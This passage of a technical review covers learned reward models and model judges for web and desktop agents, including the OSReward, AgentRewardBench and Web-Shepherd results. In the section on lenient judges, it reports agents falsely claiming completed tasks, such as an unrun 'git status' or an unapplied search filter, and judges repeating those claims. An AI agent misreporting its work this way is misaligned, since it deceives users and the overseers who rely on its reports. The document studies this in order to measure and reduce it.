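| Imitation of the demonstrations | 63.4% | – | – | – |
| InversePRM | 64.9% | 82.8% | 86.6% | – |
| AgentPRM | 64.9% | 73.9% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Expert | 91.0% | – | – | – |

The 23-point lead over imitation is far too large to be chance. It supports Choudhury's explanation that a policy trained only on expert steps recovers poorly from mistakes, while InversePRM is trained by acting in the environment. Most of the remaining gap to the expert is in two-object tasks, where InversePRM succeeds 64.7% of the time and the expert 94.1%.

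The comparison with AgentPRM is much closer. The test set has 134 tasks, so InversePRM's lead after two rounds is a single task, and AgentPRM's third round is two tasks better than InversePRM's final result. InversePRM's main advantage is in the first round. In a separate experiment, however, Choudhury kept AgentPRM's reward model and drew half of the situations for policy training from the expert's attempts. The first round then peaked at 82%, almost the same as InversePRM. A developer who has a checker may therefore get much of the benefit of demonstrations simply by using them as starting points for policy training.

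Choudhury also used the reward model without further training, by sampling up to 32 actions at each turn and taking the one with the highest Q. This raised the starting policy only from 64.9% to 69.0%, but the first-round policy from 82.8% to 88.0%. The model ranks single steps in a text game here, so the experiment doesn't test whether it can judge a whole trajectory, let alone one from a live website.

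### A discriminator on web tasks

*From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) uses web tasks. Its method, StepAgent, stops an expert trajectory just before an action and has the agent propose its own. The expert's action is the positive example and the agent's is the negative. This takes little compute because the agent never has to act in the environment, but it also means the discriminator is trained only on situations that the expert reached, not on the unfamiliar pages where errors add up.

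An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy averaged a WebShop reward of 62.6 after imitation and 67.6 after training with the discriminator. Reinforcement learning on WebShop's own final reward reached only 63.2. A StepAgent variant that trains the policy directly on the same pairs, without a discriminator, reached 67.2. On Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on recorded websites, the two StepAgent variants scored 55.9 and 55.8, against 50.3 for imitation. Comparing the agent's steps with the expert's clearly helped, but learning an explicit reward from the comparison added almost nothing.

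The Mind2Web score is also weak evidence of success. It measures how often the agent picks the same page element as the recorded demonstration, so it favors methods that copy the demonstrator.

### When the agent is right

InversePRM's starting policy solved 64.9% of the test tasks. If its success rate on the training tasks was similar, about two-thirds of the "negative" trajectories in the first round were successes.

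This does little harm if the agent's successes look like the expert's. Expert-like steps then appear in both sets, while the agent's mistakes appear only in the negative set, so the mistakes still get the lowest scores. It does more harm when the agent succeeds in a different way from the expert.

Suppose that every demonstrator finds the waterproof sneakers through the search bar. The agent uses the search bar in 80% of its attempts but writes poor queries, and it buys the right pair in only three-quarters of these. In the other 20% it browses the shop's categories, which no demonstrator did, and always buys the right pair. A discriminator that trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and attempts, and can recognize both the route and the purchase, gives each kind of run this score:

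score = share of demonstrations ÷ (share of demonstrations + share of agent's attempts)

| Run | Share of demonstrations | Share of agent's attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, buys the right pair | 100% | 60% | 0.625 |
| Browses, buys the right pair | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| Searches, buys the wrong pair | 0% | 20% | 0 |

The successful browsing run scores as low as a wrong purchase. If the agent responds by always searching, and its queries don't improve, its success rate falls from 80% to 75%, even though its average score under the same discriminator rises from 0.38 to 0.47. The penalty on browsing does no harm only if the agent also learns to search as well as the experts.

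InversePRM's use of future reward reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. After browsing to the right product, the agent chooses the color and size as an expert would, and these steps could earn some reward. But each situation includes the complete history, so the discriminator can still detect the browsing and score the later steps lower too.

Such alternatives are common in graphical interfaces. *GUI-Libra* (2026) points out that several actions can be valid in the same state, so matching the demonstrated action is an imperfect test of correctness. Hu and colleagues say a main reason to use reinforcement learning is to discover more efficient routes than the demonstrated ones. A reward for resembling the demonstrator discourages such routes. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) adds that adversarial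 methods can copy the teacher so closely that they force a course of action that doesn't suit the current state.

One fix is to limit the discriminator's input to the instruction and the finished purchase. The right pair then appears in 100% of the demonstrations and 80% of the attempts, so both successful routes score 0.56, and the wrong purchase still scores 0. This works only if the final page shows everything that matters, and it no longer provides scores for individual steps.

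A checker can also solve this problem by removing the agent's successes from the negative set. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead removes the failures, training the discriminator only on model outputs that pass a checker, so that it learns how correct model outputs differ from human ones. The discriminator's score then counts only when the checker has accepted the output. This cleanly separates checking correctness from measuring similarity to human outputs, but the discriminator's score no longer measures success.

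### The signal fades as the agent improves

Even if the agent and the expert solve tasks in the same way, the reward stops being useful once the agent takes every action as often as the expert does. At that point ℓ is 0 everywhere, so the discriminator does no better than chance, and a rare mistake that the agent and the expert both make gets the same reward as a perfect run.

The problem can appear well before that point. StepAgent's discriminator version reached its best WebShop result after seven rounds of training and then got worse. Deng and colleagues suggest that the agent's actions had become too similar to the expert's to provide a useful contrast. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) met the same difficulty when they trained models to write reasoned answers. Their critic compares an expert's answer with the model's and can label them a tie.

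This makes the last discriminator a poor reward model to keep. Suppose that by the end of training the agent always buys the right sneakers but types longer queries than the demonstrators. The discriminator can then learn to tell them apart only by query length. A developer who used it to filter another agent's trajectories could accept wrong purchases that began with a short query. For this reason, Chirra and colleagues distinguish adversarial imitation, which aims only for a good policy, from inverse reinforcement learning.

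Keeping old attempts in the negative set helps. InversePRM retains the steps of all earlier policies, and *Right in the Right Way* mixes recent outputs with older ones to stop the discriminator from forgetting. If half the negative set comes from a policy that bought the right pair 65% of the time and half from one that always buys it, a right purchase scores 0.55 and a wrong one still scores 0. The negative set still contains wrong purchases, but only the kinds that earlier versions of this agent made.

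InversePRM's scores also depend on the agent, because Q predicts what will happen if a specific policy continues the attempt. The same click may have a higher value for an agent that can recover from a wrong page than for one that can't. Before using the scores with a new agent or on new tasks, a developer should collect attempts by that agent on those tasks and retrain the reward model.

### Demonstrators with different flaws

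Experts also make mistakes, and the one in Choudhury's experiment fails 9% of the test tasks. Unless the developer removes failed demonstrations, the discriminator learns to reward them as expert behavior. When several demonstrators share a bad habit, it also learns to treat that habit as a sign of expertise.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, try to learn from people or models who are all flawed, but in different ways. For each demonstrator k, the developer declares a number ε_k, the most by which that demonstrator could fall short of the best possible behavior. A reward r is admissible only if

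(best achievable average of r) − (demonstrator k's average of r) ≤ ε_k

for every demonstrator. Each new demonstrator can rule out more rewards, and none can bring one back.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid world with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew what to do at only one of them. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, tends to give high rewards to frequent behavior. Frequency is a bad guide here because 19 of the 20 demonstrators don't know the right action at any given portal. The researchers measured how far the truly best behavior fell short under the learned reward, where 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the standard method, but from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new one.

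Many admissible rewards usually remain, including constant ones. Kim and colleagues choose among them by maximizing the difference in average reward between the demonstrators and a policy they assume to be much worse. For language models, this policy is the model before fine-tuning. Its behavior again serves as the negative example, but the limits ε_k restrict how far the reward can separate it from the demonstrators.

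Their second experiment uses arithmetic problems that each take one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of the five demonstrators uses one tool correctly and makes dummy calls to the others. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score responses, then checked how often it ranked the optimal response above one with at most one wrong call. The standard method scored 32.3%, worse than the 50% of a constant reward. The new method averaged 70.2%, and its accuracy rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five.

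This is an improvement, but the model still got a quarter of the comparisons wrong on a task that a short program could check. The model also writes all the calls in a single response, so unlike a web agent, it never has to react to an unexpected result. The method depends on the declared limits. If ε_k is too small, it can exclude the true reward, and if it is too large, it rules out very little. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data, which again requires some measure of success.

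### Letting the expert finish the attempt

A learned reward may be unnecessary if the expert is a model that can be run at any time. Lauffer and colleagues have the student start a programming task, then switch to the expert at a random turn, up to turn 30. The expert receives the student's history and completes the task from there. In one example, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it.

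They call these runs on-policy expert corrections. They keep only runs whose final code passes the task's unit tests, and train the student only on the expert's part of each run. The method therefore replaces the reward model but still needs the unit tests to check the code. The table shows how many tasks the 32-billion-parameter student solved after different kinds of training. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

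| Additional training data | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrections, training on the student's part too | 31.8% |
| Corrections, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Training on the corrected runs worked better than training on a larger number of ordinary demonstrations. The bottom two rows show that a run can pass its tests and still be bad training material. Training on the student's own steps removed nearly all of the gain, even though every run had succeeded. Lauffer and colleagues also had to remove runs in which the agent repeated the same action or kept reading files. These runs made up only 3.6% of the data in this setting, but leaving them in lowered the result by 3.6 points.

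Li, Qiang and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger. A random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts at each turn, and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. At every turn, the student learns from the action the teacher would have taken, so the training objective uses no test results or rewards. An 8-billion-parameter student reached 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 points more than with on-policy distillation, in which the student takes every action and learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

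Training on corrections is also less likely than a discriminator to penalize a route just because it is unusual. If the agent opens the category menu to look for sneakers, the expert can take over on that page and buy the right pair. Lauffer and colleagues' training ignores the agent's part of the run, so it neither rewards nor penalizes the decision to browse.

Corrections don't provide a score for choosing among attempts or filtering other agents' data, but they could supply pairs for training a reward model that does. A developer could let the agent finish the same attempt without help and pair its ending with the expert's. Both trajectories would share the opening, including any unusual route, so the reward model couldn't use it to tell them apart. The developer would still need a checker or a judge to confirm that the expert's ending succeeded and the agent's failed.

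## How accurately do models judge whether a trajectory succeeded?

Many of the methods described so far rely on a model's judgment of whether a trajectory succeeded. Measuring how often these judgments are right requires comparing them with careful human labels. The broadest such comparison is OSReward, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues published in July 2026.

### Twenty-seven judges on the same trajectories

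Annotators prepared about 1,500 instructions for websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and about 800 passed a check by other annotators. Agents running on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted those that passed. Three annotators labeled each attempt independently, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures. Success requires evidence, so an agent that states a product's price from memory fails even if the price is right.

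A subset of 284 trajectories, OSReward-Hard, consists mostly of runs on which the annotators first disagreed. Many are failures that look like completed tasks.

Sun and colleagues prompted 27 general models to judge whether a trajectory was a success or a failure. Each model received the instruction, the agent's written reasoning and actions for every step, and the last five screenshots. The table compares six of these models with a judge that always answers "fail". "S" is success recall and "F" is failure recall. All values are percentages.

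| Judge | Full set: accuracy | S | F | Hard set: accuracy | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 63.0 | 30.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 69.0 | 39.4 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 46.3 | 31.1 | 98.8 | 1.5 |
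| Always "fail" | 56.8 | 0 | 100 | 69.7 | 0 | 100 |

Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge on the hard set, was no more accurate than a judge that always answers "fail". The published percentages imply that the hard set has 86 successes and 198 failures, so always answering "fail" gets 198 trajectories right. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified 60 successes and 138 failures, which also makes 198. Its balanced accuracy was about 70%, compared with 50% for always answering "fail", so it can tell successes from failures to some extent. All 27 judges averaged 52% accuracy on the hard set.

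The hard set is deliberately unrepresentative, so its scores indicate which mistakes judges make, but not how often they make them in ordinary use. Judges did worst on Windows and best on mobile. They were also worse at catching failures where the agent misread the screen than planning failures, which usually leave traces in the agent's written reasoning.

### Judges accept too many failures

Across judges, accepted failures outnumbered rejected successes three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. Part of this comes from the data, because a judge with equal recalls would still accept 1.3 failures for every success it rejected. But the recalls are far from equal. Averaged over all 27 judges, success recall is 93% and failure recall is 77%. (These averages imply a ratio above four to one, so the published ratio may cover fewer judges.)

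The most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as complete, which made up two-thirds of all errors. Sun and colleagues call it the leading error of every judge, but by their own figures GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake more often, rejecting about 119 successes and accepting about 45 failures.

In many of these false successes, the agent ends by claiming to have finished. One task required the agent to run "git status". The command never appears in the terminal, but the judge gave more weight to the agent's account of its own work. The judging prompt already included a warning that the action history may contain false claims of success, so a general warning is evidently not enough. Sun and colleagues suggest adding an explicit instruction to verify completion, but they haven't tested this.

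Leniency matters for the data sets in earlier sections. GPT-4o, which *OS-Genesis* used for grading, accepted 31% of the failed trajectories in the full set and 83% of those in the hard set. *OS-Genesis* used a different grading prompt, so these rates don't apply to it exactly.

### The text matters more than extra screenshots

Sun and colleagues changed the judges' input one part at a time. A verdict is flipped if it differs from the same judge's verdict in the main test.

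| Change | Effect on accuracy | Flipped verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two, instead of the last five | less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Agent's reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Reasoning and actions both removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Nothing changed, but the judge's output sampled at random | almost none | 6–9% |

Varying the number of screenshots from 1 to 16 changed accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. Removing the text lowered accuracy most on web tasks, where the words an agent typed may no longer be visible in the last few screenshots.

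Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's text than on the screen, and that this is why they accept confident but false claims of success. The first conclusion needs qualifying, because each of these visual tests left the judge with at least one screenshot. The tests show that additional screenshots add little, but not that a judge could do without any.

The second part is plausible but unproven. Removing the reasoning alone lowered the score by only 1.8 points, so most of the loss came from removing the actions, and a list of clicks and typed words is evidence rather than a claim. The text also helps on balance, since accuracy fell without it. A direct test would remove only the agent's closing claim and measure whether failure recall rises.

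Lù and colleagues give examples of judges that repeat an agent's mistake. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it was the one requested, and the judge reported that the agent had reached the correct page. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have applied it, and the judge repeated that claim.

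The last row of the table matters to anyone who uses verdicts as labels. When a judge runs twice on the same trajectories, its average accuracy barely changes, but several percent of the individual labels do. These changes mostly cancel out in an estimate of an agent's success rate, but each label in a training set still depends on which run produced it.

### More thinking, more votes, more money

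Longer reasoning helped weak judges most. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 2.8 points but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 0.4. GPT-5.5 improved from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest.

Voting helped little because judges tend to fail on the same trajectories. If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time. In the actual test, a vote of the top three beat the best single judge by about one point. Cohen's kappa between the top judges was about 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

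Sun and colleagues also calculated that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of trajectories, and inferred that the pool almost always contains a correct verdict. This is weaker evidence of the pool's usefulness than it looks, because a useless pool of two judges, one that always accepts and one that always rejects, would always contain a correct verdict.

The remaining option is to pay for the best judge. Judging the 1,019 trajectories cost $86 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. Gemini 3 Flash cost $2 and was less than three points worse on the full set, but scored 57.0% on the hard set. Costs grow quickly in reinforcement learning, where even a modest run of 200 updates, each with 16 attempts at 16 tasks, needs 51,200 verdicts. Sun and colleagues estimate that these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5, compared with $68 for OS-Shepherd-9B,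 the 9-billion-parameter model they trained.

### The two benchmarks of 2025

Two earlier benchmarks had already found that judges were unreliable.

| | AgentRewardBench | *CUARewardBench* | OSReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Labeled trajectories | 1,302 | 272 | 1,019 |
| Environments | Websites | Ubuntu desktop | Web, Windows, Ubuntu, Android |
| Share of successes | about 27% (test set) | 51% | 43% |
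| Judges | 12 | 7 models, with up to 3 prompts | 27 |
| Best single judge | 69.8% precision | 82.0% accuracy | 89.7% accuracy |

The scores from 2025 are out of date because they come from older models. Lù and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *CUARewardBench* covers open models such as Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.5V. OSReward's scores will also become outdated, since its best judges came out in the spring of 2026. The kinds of mistake judges make have changed more slowly than their scores. In an example from AgentRewardBench, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge described it as purchased.

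Lù and colleagues also show that judging errors can reverse the ranking of two agents. On WebArena, their experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge estimated these rates at 50.0% and 52.6%, while the benchmark's official rules gave 25.6% and 29.5%. Both methods ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher, even though the judge overestimated both agents' success rates and the rules underestimated them.

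*CUARewardBench* shows how much a judge's strictness depends on the prompt. When asked only whether the task was completed, Qwen2.5-VL-32B correctly identified 80.6% of successful trajectories and 65.2% of failed ones. When also asked for redundant steps and the first error, it correctly identified 69.1% of successes and 82.0% of failures. The second prompt made the model stricter but changed its accuracy by less than three points. OSReward uses one prompt for all 27 judges, so some of the leniency it measures may come from that prompt.

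*CUARewardBench* also tests a unanimous vote, which uses two models and two prompts across three runs and keeps a verdict only when all three agree. The precision of the accepted trajectories rose to 89.8%, compared with 81.6% for a majority vote of the same runs, but about a third of the trajectories received no verdict. Discarding those is acceptable when building a data set, but the ones kept are likely to be easier. A reward model trained only on them learns from few of the disputed cases that make up OSReward-Hard.

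*CUARewardBench* also has human labels for 346 individual steps, which models judged less accurately than whole runs. The best single judge got 67.9% of them right. The annotators chose good steps that weren't obvious and bad steps that looked reasonable, so an average step is probably easier to judge.

### Trained reward models are mostly missing

These benchmarks mainly test prompted judges. The exceptions are OS-Shepherd, which learned from judges' verdicts, and SEAgent's reward model, which learned from GPT-4o's labels and appears in *CUARewardBench*. Neither got its labels from demonstrations. None of the benchmarks includes ARMAP, ProgRM or InversePRM. Sun and colleagues left out specialized reward models because these have their own input formats and don't cover all the platforms.

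These results still matter for reward models learned from demonstrations because many pipelines have a prompted judge choose which trajectories count as demonstrations. The judge's leniency can then carry over to the reward model. The benchmarks also show that trajectory records are hard for any model to interpret.

A trained reward model can be too strict as well as too lenient. SEAgent's model identified 91.0% of failed trajectories but only 20.1% of successful ones, while its untrained base model, with the same prompt, identified 69.2% and 50.4%. Training can make a model stricter or more lenient, depending on the successes and failures it learned from.

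These benchmarks also test whether a model can judge if an attempt succeeded, but a reward model trained on pairs learns to rank attempts. It could rank well and still do badly on these benchmarks, or have a good threshold for separating success from failure and still rank near misses badly. A fairer test would collect several successful and failed attempts at each instruction and measure how often the reward model scores a success above a failure. OSReward has attempts from only one to three agents per instruction, so it offers few such comparisons.

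### The same judge looks worse when successes are rare

Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. OS-Shepherd-9B has a success recall of 86.6% and a failure recall of 86.0% on the full OSReward set. At these rates, if an agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts, the model would accept about 87 of the successes and 126 of the 900 failures, so only about 41% of the accepted trajectories would be real successes.

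In general, if π is the agent's success rate, S is success recall and F is failure recall, then

precision = πS ÷ [πS + (1 − π)(1 − F)]

The table applies this formula to four success rates. The last column uses OS-Shepherd-9B's recalls on the hard set, 66.3% and 57.6%.

| True success rate | Share accepted | Precision | Precision with hard-set recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.3% | 86% | 61% |
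| 25% | 32.2% | 67% | 34% |
| 10% | 21.3% | 41% | 15% |
| 2% | 15.5% | 11% | 3% |

This problem doesn't show up on a balanced benchmark, where half the attempts succeed. There, the failures that the reward model wrongly accepts nearly cancel out the successes it wrongly rejects, so the share of trajectories it accepts is almost exactly the true success rate. When the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the same reward model accepts 21% of trajectories, more than twice the true rate. Its accuracy is about 86% in both cases, but at a 10% success rate, a judge that always answered "fail" would be 90% accurate.

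When successes are rare, precision depends far more on failure recall than on success recall. At a 10% success rate, perfect success recall would raise the precision only from 41% to 44%, while a failure recall of 95% would raise it to 66%. A precision of 90% would require a failure recall of 98.9%. No judge in OSReward comes close to that, and GPT-5.2, which has the highest failure recall, rejects more than a quarter of the successes.

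The recalls also change with the agent and the tasks, since a stronger agent's failures look more like successes. A developer therefore has to label a sample of trajectories from the agent and tasks being judged rather than rely on the benchmark's recalls.

The precisions reported in AgentRewardBench and *CUARewardBench*, both from 2025, aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks contain different shares of successful trajectories. About 27% of the AgentRewardBench test trajectories are successes, against 51% in *CUARewardBench*. The best judge in AgentRewardBench had a precision of 69.8%, while GLM-4.5V reached 82.9% in *CUARewardBench*. By the formula, GLM-4.5V would have a precision of about 63% on a set with 27% successes if its recalls stayed the same. The trajectories differ in other ways too, so these figures don't show which judge is better.

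### How reliable are the human labels?

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the labels, and people disagree about success. In OSReward, all three annotators agreed on 75% of trajectories, and two of them agreed on 83.3% on average. If their mistakes were independent, each annotator would have been right about 91% of the time, which is close to the best judge's accuracy. Lù and colleagues had one agent's WebArena trajectories labeled by a second annotator, who agreed with the first on 89.3%.

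Review improves the labels but doesn't make them perfect. When senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for OSReward-Hard, they found 18 with the wrong label. Sun and colleagues also discarded 109 trajectories with remaining quality problems, about 10% of those annotated. Discarding them makes the benchmark cleaner, but a reward model in use has to score such trajectories too.

Some disagreements come from different definitions of success. CUARewardBench counts a run as a failure if it causes harmful changes that someone would have to undo. AgentRewardBench labels side effects separately, so an agent that buys the right sneakers and an unwanted pair of sandals could count as a success. A judge that accepts this run could be right on AgentRewardBench and wrong on CUARewardBench.

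Hand-written checkers are no more reliable as a standard. Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' checkers on about a quarter of desktop verdicts. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, 88% of the disagreements were trajectories that the judge accepted and the checker rejected, which Sun and colleagues see as the same leniency. Agreement fell from 76% to 57% on runs of more than 16 steps, which they attribute to the last five screenshots not being enough to confirm a long task.

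Some of these apparent false successes may be the checkers' mistakes, since a checker that is too strict can make a judge look lenient. The official web rules that Lù and colleagues examined accepted only 55.9% of true successes. A judge that matched the human experts perfectly would have disagreed with those rules on about 15% of trajectories, and about 80% of those disagreements would have looked like false successes. OSWorld's checkers inspect the machine and may be more accurate than the web rules, so this calculation doesn't show that the judges were right.

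Finally, the record may not show whether the agent succeeded. In one *CUARewardBench* task, the agent had to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes. It succeeded, but no screenshot showed the file's size. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) list file changes, application settings and background processes as other outcomes that screenshots can miss. They let their judge inspect the environment when the record is insufficient.

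*CUARewardBench* analyzed 53 errors and attributed only one to missing evidence of this kind. The true share could be higher, because an annotator who sees only the screenshots can make the same wrong guess as the judge, and the benchmark then counts the verdict as correct. AgentRewardBench guards against this by letting annotators look at the environment when the screenshots aren't enough.

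## Do learned rewards carry over to unseen websites, applications and tasks?

Trajectory reward models are most useful on tasks without a checker, and developers can't collect training data for every such task. A model trained on some websites and applications therefore has to judge attempts on others. Papers call these attempts "unseen" or "out of distribution", which can mean several things:

| What changes | Example for a model trained on the sneaker shop | What could mislead the model |
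|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Buying a tent from the same shop | Requirements it has never had to check |
| Website | Buying sneakers from another shop | A different layout and different conventions |
| Kind of task | Booking a flight | Different signs that the task is finished |
| Platform | Buying sneakers in a phone app | Different screens and actions |
| Agent | Judging an agent that writes in another style | Wording that used to indicate success or failure |
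| Length | Comparing 40 pairs before buying one | Evidence that appears only early in the record |

A new benchmark often changes some combination of website, application and task, but it can also change less than its name suggests. For example, ARMAP's "unseen" ScienceWorld tasks take place in the same simulated environment as its training tasks.

### Expert steps from some websites, tests on others

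*Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trained a process reward model for web agents on human demonstrations. Experts wrote instructions and carried them out, and ten reviewers removed vague instructions and runs that nobody could reproduce. For negative examples, several models proposed five actions at each step of a demonstration, and the researchers kept those that differed from the expert's action. Some of these were also valid, such as clicking on a search bar before typing in it, so the researchers filtered them out with rules. This produced 40,000 pairs, each contrasting two actions at the same point in a demonstration.

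To make the model less dependent on particular websites, GPT-4o turned each demonstration into a checklist of a few broad subgoals. An item might be to filter the results, without naming each filter. Web-Shepherd learned to write such a checklist for a new instruction and then, at each step, to mark every item as "yes", "no" or "in progress". The reward is

average over checklist items of [P(yes) + 0.5 × P(in progress)]

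Suppose the checklist for the sneakers has three items: find a suitable pair, select the options, and buy the pair. If the agent has found the pair and selected the color but not the size, a confident and correct model scores the three items 1, 0.5 and 0, so the reward is 0.5.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the model could pick the expert's action from five candidates. The table shows how often it did so at every step of a task.

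| Reward model | Mind2Web, new tasks | Mind2Web, new websites | Mind2Web, new domains | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a checklist | 7.5% | 5.1% | 11.6% | 15.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | 55.0% | 43.6% | 47.1% | 60.0% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 57.5% | 51.3% | 61.2% | 85.0% |

The column names come from Mind2Web, where "new" means absent from Mind2Web's own training data. But experts recorded Web-Shepherd's demonstrations on websites from the same Mind2Web pool, so those demonstrations may include some of the "new" websites. The Web-Shepherd paper describes only the WebArena set as out of distribution.

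Web-Shepherd did best on that set, but this is weak evidence that new websites are no harder. The WebArena percentages are all multiples of 5, which suggests only 20 tasks. The measure also depends heavily on task length, since a model that picks the right action 90% of the time would get every step right in 73% of three-step tasks but only 35% of ten-step tasks. In addition, the correct answer is always a person's action. If the other candidates came from models, as they did in training, a reward model could score well by recognizing how people browse.

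A test with live agents on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks with corrected checkers, avoids that shortcut. At each step the policy proposed five actions, and the system executed the one with the highest reward. With the 8B Web-Shepherd scoring the actions, GPT-4o-mini completed 57 tasks, up from 39 without it, and GPT-4o completed 65, up from 52. When GPT-4o-mini scored the actions using a checklist, GPT-4o completed only 44. The process reward therefore helped on websites that Web-Shepherd had not trained on, though not on all of them. On GitLab, where GPT-4o was already strongest, it completed 15 of 32 tasks with Web-Shepherd and 18 without it.

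The training objective also seems to affect transfer. Web-Shepherd learns to write out an assessment and a verdict. Kim and colleagues trained another version of the 3B model on the same data with the Bradley–Terry loss, and found that it did worse, especially on WebArena, and made poor use of the checklist. ARMAP uses the same loss, so its reward model may have a similar weakness on new websites, but one comparison on such a small set can't establish that.

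### Is it better to tune the scorer or the agent?

A developer with data from a few tasks could use it to train either a reward model or the policy. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two options, using labels from automatic checkers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama agent explored WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld with a tree search. The search labeled each situation with the average final reward of the attempts that passed through it, and the reward model learned to predict that average by minimizing squared error.

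In a preliminary experiment, a policy tuned on one task improved on that task but got worse on the others. A reward model tuned on one task and used to choose among five attempts mostly improved results on the other tasks too. Xia and colleagues suggest that a tuned policy overfits to the action sequences in its training data. A simpler reason may also be that a bad reward model can do no worse than pick the worst of the original policy's attempts, while tuning the policy can make all of them worse.

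They then trained one reward model on all three environments and tested it on six others, with an untuned Llama 8B as the policy. The prompted judge is also an 8B model.

| Environment | One greedy attempt | Best-of-5, prompted judge | Best-of-5, AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three training environments | 52.5 | 48.0 | 60.1 |
| BabyAI (household-style tasks in a grid) | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
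| Jericho (text adventures) | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Tool queries | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Tool operations | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |

AgentRM improves on a greedy attempt by an average of 9.7 points in the six new environments and 7.6 in the three familiar ones, so there is no sign that it helps less in new environments. But much of the gain in the new environments comes from the maze, where the test set probably has only 25 mazes, since every score is a multiple of 4. The average gain in the other five is 6.0 points. BabyAI has the next largest gain, and Xia and colleagues point out that it resembles ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two of the familiar environments.

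Training did not help everywhere. AgentRM's choices were worse than a single greedy attempt on the planning puzzles, and the untrained judge did slightly better than AgentRM on tool queries. None of the new environments is a website, so the evaluation tests transfer to new kinds of task but not to new sites.

Xia and colleagues also changed how ALFWorld's instructions describe the available actions. Agent-FLAN, a policy whose training included ALFWorld, had a success rate of 67.2% with the original wording, but one of the five changes reduced it to 1.5%. The untuned policy with AgentRM stayed between 48.5% and 54.5%. AgentRM may have contributed little to this stability, because the untuned policy never trained on ALFWorld and so had no wording to memorize. Results for the untuned policy without AgentRM would have settled this.

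### Training a judge on what other judges agree about

OS-Shepherd covers more platforms than either of these models. Its labels come from several strong prompted judges, which assessed each trajectory from different numbers of screenshots. Because a vote among judges barely improves on the best one, Sun and colleagues used agreement to filter the data. They kept a trajectory for training only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. About 85% of the trajectories met this condition.

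This filter removes doubtful cases but not mistakes that all the judges share. If every judge accepts an agent's false claim that it bought the right sneakers, the trajectory enters the data as a success.

The final set has 96,600 samples from about 70,000 trajectories. Half of the samples come from desktop computers, 44% from the web and 5% from phones. Successes make up 59% of the samples, and the failures are real failed attempts, not altered successes. Sun and colleagues collected some of the trajectories with agents from several model families and took the rest from public data sets.

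Training has two stages:

1. In supervised training, Qwen3.5-9B learns to reproduce a judge's written reasoning and verdict. The reasoning usually comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro.
2. Reinforcement learning uses about 3,100 trajectories, mostly false successes. The model's most probable verdict on these is wrong, but some of its randomly sampled verdicts are right. It writes eight assessments of each trajectory and earns 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format and 0 for any other format.

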